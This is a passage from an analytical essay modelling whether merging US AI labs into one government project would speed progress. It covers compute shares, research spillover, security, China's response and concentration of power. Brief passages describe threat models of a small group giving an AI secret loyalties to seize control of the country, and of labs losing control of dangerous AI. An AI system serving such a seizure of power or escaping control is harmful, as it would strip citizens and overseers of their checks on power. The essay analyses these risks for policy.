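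Secrecy can also undo the gains from pooling. The wartime project told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs, and Aschenbrenner wants strict vetting, constant monitoring and secure rooms for AI researchers. These measures would make leaks less likely, but if they also stopped teams from reading each other's results, the project would lose some of the benefit of merging. Teams that were completely sealed off would progress no faster than isolated rival laboratories.

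### Bureaucracy and lost time

Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive, and thinks these effects might outweigh the speed-up from pooling compute. With the five developers merged and λ at 0.5, bureaucracy would have to make research 47% less productive to cancel the gain over an isolated OpenAI. The loss would only have to be 13% if OpenAI already has a useful inflow of 0.2 from its rivals.

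Setting up a merger also takes time. The companies have different code, and some of them rely on Google's or Amazon's chips instead of Nvidia's, so their teams couldn't immediately use each other's machines. If a merger stopped all research for six months and then made it 1.9 times as fast, the merged laboratory would need almost seven more months to reach the point the companies would have reached without merging. If a takeoff lasted less than a year, a government that merged the companies after it began would probably slow its own side down.

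Governments have been slow to act before. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, but Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and that the responsible committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, believed the authorities had delayed the project by at least a year, which is as much time as Berg and Ho think consolidation alone would save.

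A single project would also lose competitive pressure. Companies now spend heavily partly because they fear each other, whereas a government project would depend on annual votes in Congress, a risk that Genesis illustrates. Forethought adds that rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and to look more responsible than one another. Regulation could limit the harm from racing while keeping these benefits, though Forethought admits that good regulation is difficult in such a new field.

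Each project also adds another chance of a disastrous mistake. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. The real figure would probably be lower, because laboratories that use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. This argument favours a single project only if that project is about as careful as each of the five would have been.

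### Security and the response from China

Supporters of a government project often argue for it mainly on security grounds. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies can't withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal their models. If these claims are right, better security could matter more than pooled compute, because China's lag would depend more on what it learns from American research than on its supply of chips.

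A government could protect several companies without merging them, by providing security itself or requiring it by law. Forethought's researchers, who say they are not security experts, see no reason in principle why this couldn't work. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might start earlier and be more serious.

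Merging could also provoke China to do the same. The next table gives an illustrative calculation based on the compute available at the end of 2025. It assumes that the largest Chinese developer could use a quarter of China's compute, that both sides have equally good software, and that nothing passes between them.

| Who merges | American leader's chips, relative to the Chinese leader's | Relative research speed at λ = 0.5 |
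|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Only the United States | 8.6 times | 2.9 times |
| Only China | 0.6 times | 0.8 times |
| Both | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

Each country gains by merging its companies' efforts, whatever the other does. If both merge, both work faster, but the American lead shrinks slightly. So a merger lengthens the American lead only if China can't or won't do the same. The Chinese government could probably bring its companies together at least as quickly as the American government.

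The United States could also use part of a longer lead to pause when AI became most dangerous. Forethought doubts that it would, because a government that had justified its project as a race against China would find it politically hard to stop. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips.

### Concentration of power

Forethought thinks centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very uncertain. A single project would have no domestic competitor able to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, and it would work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could. A small group might find it easier to give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize control of the country.

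Pooling compute also strengthens the effect of a software lead. In the earlier example, a company with 11% of the world's chips and a four-month lead at thousandfold annual growth had 55% of the world's effective compute. In an illustrative calculation, the merged laboratory would have 86% with the same lead.

Aschenbrenner worries about power too, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a company with superintelligent AI could overthrow the government, and that courts, elections and the military's chain of command have restrained official power for centuries, while company boards have no such record. Forethought replies that rules for a single project would be policies that its leaders could abandon once they were powerful enough, whereas companies share their products because they need customers to survive. The disagreement is largely about whether constitutional checks or commercial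 competition would better restrain whoever controls the AI. Forethought also puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many in the field do. Readers who think it is higher have more reason to accept concentrated power in return for less racing.

Some designs fall between one project and many. A central project could train and test the largest models, then let several companies adapt and sell versions slightly behind the best. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

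Forethought also suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at least ten times less effective compute than its best. If physical compute stays fixed and software efficiency triples each year, the leader's best model would be about 25 months ahead of the newest one it had to sell. If efficiency instead grew a thousandfold each year, that lead would be four months. The rule would therefore allow a much shorter lead during a fast takeoff than during slow progress, though rivals would still need enough chips to use the models they bought.

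## The separate effects combined in one calculation

Dividing compute slows each developer, results from rivals speed it up, and rivalry may increase the total number of chips. One formula can combine all three effects. For a developer with compute share s_i, software progress at the start of a software-only takeoff is:

rate relative to the aggregate developer = K^λ × (s_i^λ + θ × sum of rivals' s_j^λ)

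K is total compute relative to what the aggregate developer would have, so it is 1 if rivalry adds no chips. Inside the brackets, the first term is the developer's own research and the second is what it gains from rivals, where θ is the fraction of their progress it can use.

The formula uses the within-organisation reading of λ (crowding only among colleagues), so it applies λ to each laboratory separately and adds the results. It also assumes that all developers start with equally good software and put the same fraction of their compute into research. All calculations using the formula are illustrative.

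### OpenAI, its rivals and a merger

At the end of 2025 the five largest American developers had these shares of the world's AI compute: OpenAI 10.9%, Google DeepMind 9.9%, Anthropic 7.4%, Meta 6.2% and SpaceXAI 3.8%. With λ = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each share. OpenAI's is 0.33, and those of its four rivals add up to 1.03. If K is 1, OpenAI's rate is 0.33 + 1.03 × θ.

If OpenAI learns nothing from the others (θ = 0), it progresses at a third of the aggregate developer's speed. It progresses at 0.85 times that speed when θ = 0.5 and 1.36 times when θ = 1, and the two speeds are equal when θ is about 0.65. OpenAI can go faster than the aggregate developer, which is one enormous organisation and therefore subject to the full congestion penalty.

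A merger of the five developers would have 38.2% of world compute and a rate of 0.62. Merging therefore speeds OpenAI up only if θ is below about 0.28. The threshold is higher for Anthropic (0.32) and SpaceXAI (0.36) because smaller developers gain more from the pooled chips.

Inflow also brings the developers' speeds closer together. OpenAI improves its software 1.7 times as fast as SpaceXAI without inflow, but only 9% faster at θ = 0.5. So if all five developers learn equally from each other, inflow speeds up the field and makes it harder for one company to pull away.

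Now suppose that competition doubles the total supply of chips and every developer keeps its share. Then K is 2 and every rate rises by a factor of 1.41. At θ = 0.5, OpenAI's rate goes from 0.85 to 1.20, so the extra investment more than makes up for the division of compute. If a merged laboratory faced no competition and bought only the original number of chips, the merger would speed OpenAI up only if θ were below 0.10. These figures assume that the number of chips doubles, but developers that spend twice as much may only drive up chip prices.

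### If crowding happens across the whole field

On the field-wide reading, λ already includes the overlap between laboratories, so only spillover, the fraction of rivals' results that arrives in time, still has to enter the formula. A simple version counts a rival that shares half its results as half a rival:

rate relative to the aggregate developer = K^λ × (s_i + spillover × sum of rivals' s_j)^λ

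The next table shows OpenAI's rate on both readings at λ = 0.5. The column headings give θ for the within-organisation rows and spillover for the field-wide rows.

| Reading of λ | K | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within organisations | 1 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| Within organisations | 2 | 0.47 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| Field-wide | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
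| Field-wide | 2 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On the field-wide reading, merging never slows OpenAI down if the number of chips stays the same. It makes OpenAI 25% faster if OpenAI already receives half of its rivals' results, and makes no difference if it receives all of them. Separate laboratories can still be faster if rivalry brings in more chips. If rivalry doubles the supply, OpenAI is faster without the merger whenever spillover is above 0.30.

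As with equal laboratories, the two readings differ mainly in how much overlap they assume. The field-wide rate with full sharing, 0.62, matches the within-organisation rate at θ = 0.28, which corresponds to an overlap of about 72%. A modeller who knew the true overlap could set θ from it and would not have to choose between the readings.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the within-organisation case with θ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and K = 1, where OpenAI's rate is 0.85, and changes one input at a time.

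| Input | Range | OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useful inflow (θ) | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 1.36 |
| Congestion parameter (λ) | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.09 to 0.51 |
| Total compute (K) | 1 to 2 | 0.85 to 1.20 |
| Chips operating worldwide | 16 million to 12 million H100-equivalents | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| OpenAI's own chips | Epoch AI's 90% interval | 0.79 to 0.88 |

The range for λ runs from *GATE*'s default to the Full Takeoff Model's. θ gets its full range because nobody has measured it, and this makes it the largest source of uncertainty in the rate. If evidence narrowed θ to between 0.1 and 0.4, the rate would vary only from 0.43 to 0.74, and λ would become the larger source of uncertainty.

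Whether a merger would speed OpenAI up depends on both λ and θ. At a λ of 0.4, it would do so only if θ is below 0.20, and at a λ of 0.7 that threshold rises to 0.49. More accurate chip counts would do little to settle the question.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only the five developers, who use 38% of the world's AI compute, and omits results that come from elsewhere. Suppose four Chinese developers each had 4.4% of world compute, roughly a quarter of what Chinese companies can use. If OpenAI also had a useful inflow of 0.5 from them, its rate would rise from 0.85 to 1.27.

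That increase is probably too large because the formula ignores duplication among the rivals themselves. This error grows with the number of laboratories. If 50 equal laboratories divided the five developers' compute, the formula would give each 2.2 times the aggregate developer's speed at θ = 0.5. In reality, θ would fall as more laboratories pursued the same ideas.

Developers' shares of world compute also change. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reached 14%, consistent with the forecast of their combined share for the end of 2026, OpenAI's rate at θ = 0.5 would rise to 0.94. Differences in how developers use their chips matter less. If Anthropic put 60% of its compute into research and the others put 50%, OpenAI's rate would rise by less than 2% and Anthropic's by about 3%.

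A fall in θ during takeoff would matter much more. If leading developers stopped publishing and selling their best models, and OpenAI's inflow dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, its progress would slow by about half. OpenAI's inflow would also fall if it pulled ahead, since less of what its rivals found would be new to it. The formula gives only the initial rate, so a full projection would have to recalculate θ and every developer's software as takeoff went on.

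A constant λ may be wrong too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. Engineers at a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits, since some experiments need the results of earlier ones and a million AI researchers have to coordinate their work. Whether progress accelerates then also depends on how quickly better tools raise the limit.

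Such a limit would weaken the case for pooling compute. Suppose no laboratory could use more research effort than 10% of the world's chips can supply. OpenAI alone would then work as fast as the merged laboratory or the aggregate developer, and anything useful it learned from its rivals would put it ahead of both. It would not gain that lead if the limit came from a sequence of experiments that every laboratory had to go through anyway.

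The correction for a model fitted to OpenAI's past progress is the rate under the new conditions divided by the rate under the old ones. The rates calculated here, like the ratios for a single isolated developer, are not themselves corrections for such a model.

### A leader and a follower in Gan's model

Some takeoff models published in 2026 include more than one developer or country. The one closest to this calculation is in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which studies how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In its model, the leader's research speed rises with the square root of its research compute, equivalent to a λ of 0.5. A follower six months behind does its own research and also closes 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month by learning from the leader, while the leader learns nothing from the follower.

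At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. This inflow equals about half of the leader's own speed, so it corresponds to a θ of 0.5, which matches the middle case above. The match is not independent evidence, because Gan derived the inflow from a scenario by the AI Futures Project instead of measuring it. In that scenario, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

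The derivation is simple if the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Write u for the ratio of what the follower gets from the leader to what it finds itself at the moment the leader stops. Then:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

A catch-up time of twice the lag requires a u of about 3.9, meaning 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. For the same catch-up time, that share would be 58% if the lag were eight months instead of six, and 94% if it were four. The result therefore depends heavily on rough estimates of the lag and the catch-up time.

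Gan's model also treats learning differently from the combined formula. In the formula, rivals stop learning from the leader as soon as the leader stops research. In Gan's model, the follower continues to learn from what the leader has already found, though more slowly as the gap closes. With Gan's parameters, the follower catches up in 12 months when it can learn from the leader's earlier work as well as do its own research. With its own research alone, it would need about 20 months, according to an illustrative calculation. Gan's treatment is more realistic for a pause, because papers and released models remain available after their developer stops working.

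However, the follower's own research looks too weak in Gan's model. At the same capability and date, it runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, which at λ = 0.5 would correspond to less than 2% of the leader's compute. China's share of world compute would let it work at about 44% of the American speed. Because the modeled follower is so slow, the leader can cut research from 50% of its compute to less than 1% and never be overtaken. If the follower worked at 44% of the leader's speed, the leader would have to keep about 10% of its compute in research.

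### Networks of laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether exchange between laboratories can change both the speed of progress and whether gains compound. In the model, compounding depends on the ratio of how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes the next improvement. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

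Each laboratory has such a ratio for its own work, and other ratios for what it gains from improvements at other laboratories. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a ratio of 0.6 for their own work and 0.5 for gains from the other. The ratio for the pair is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1, so gains compound across the two laboratories even though neither could sustain compounding gains alone.

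The 0.6 is close to a recent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, or 0.6 of the required amount, and they think the effect has been increasing.

In the combined formula, by contrast, θ changes how fast software improves but not the condition for acceleration. If all developers have equally good software, better software speeds up each one's research in the same proportion, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1, whatever θ is. The two differ because the formula treats a rival's result as a finished improvement, while Burtsev treats it as making the receiving laboratory's own research more productive. If Burtsev is right, the progress of a laboratory that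 cut itself off could be slower and also stop accelerating.

Burtsev simulates three groups of developers and, for comparison, a single developer. In the table, AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) are chosen points on the model's capability scale. The delay is the time before an improvement makes further research more productive.

| Case | Research effort | Delay | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
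|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer | 1.0 | 0.5 years | 12.90 | 11.83 |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The open group has 20% less research effort than the closed laboratories but reaches AGI about eight months earlier and ASI about four years earlier. This is consistent with the combined formula, in which good exchange can outweigh a loss of resources. But the three groups differ in effort, delay and exchange at the same time, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from exchange. The model's parameters are all illustrative, and it doesn't divide a fixed stock of compute among the developers, so its groups don't bear the loss that the compute shares represent.

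The other models with several actors are harder to compare. Sytsma's model of two economic blocs tracks the gaps between them rather than each bloc's speed relative to a single developer. In the model, a follower gains much more from acting while the gaps are small. Leads that grow through deployment and investment can still be delayed or prevented, but a lead from AI improving itself is generally hard to stop once it has begun.

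*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares leading models with models trained on small budgets. It assumes that better algorithms benefit every developer, equivalent to a spillover of 1, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. If leading companies kept their methods secret, small developers might catch up much more slowly. They would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remained public, but a takeoff that lasts months could be over before they did.

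### Data that would settle the inflow

The best available data on shared progress are not enough to determine θ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Companies also differed greatly. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

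The factor of 7.5 could mean that laboratories learned from each other, which would imply a high θ, or that each made the same discoveries separately, which would imply a low one. Both would look the same in the data. The differences between companies are also ambiguous, because Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model among a developer's own techniques. Some of what looks like a company secret may therefore have come from another company through distillation.

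λ would be easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both made progress 1.41 times as fast, λ within that laboratory would be 0.5. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could extend this experiment to measure overlap by keeping some groups apart and counting how often they found the same improvement.

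Measuring θ between real companies would require the research records of at least two of them. For each important improvement, the records would have to show when each company found or began using it, and how much compute it saved. An evaluator could then work out what fraction of one company's gains the other had already made, and what fraction of the rest reached the other within, say, three months. The companies could publish these two fractions without revealing the methods behind them. Repeating the measurement every few months would also show whether θ was falling as AI took over more of the research.
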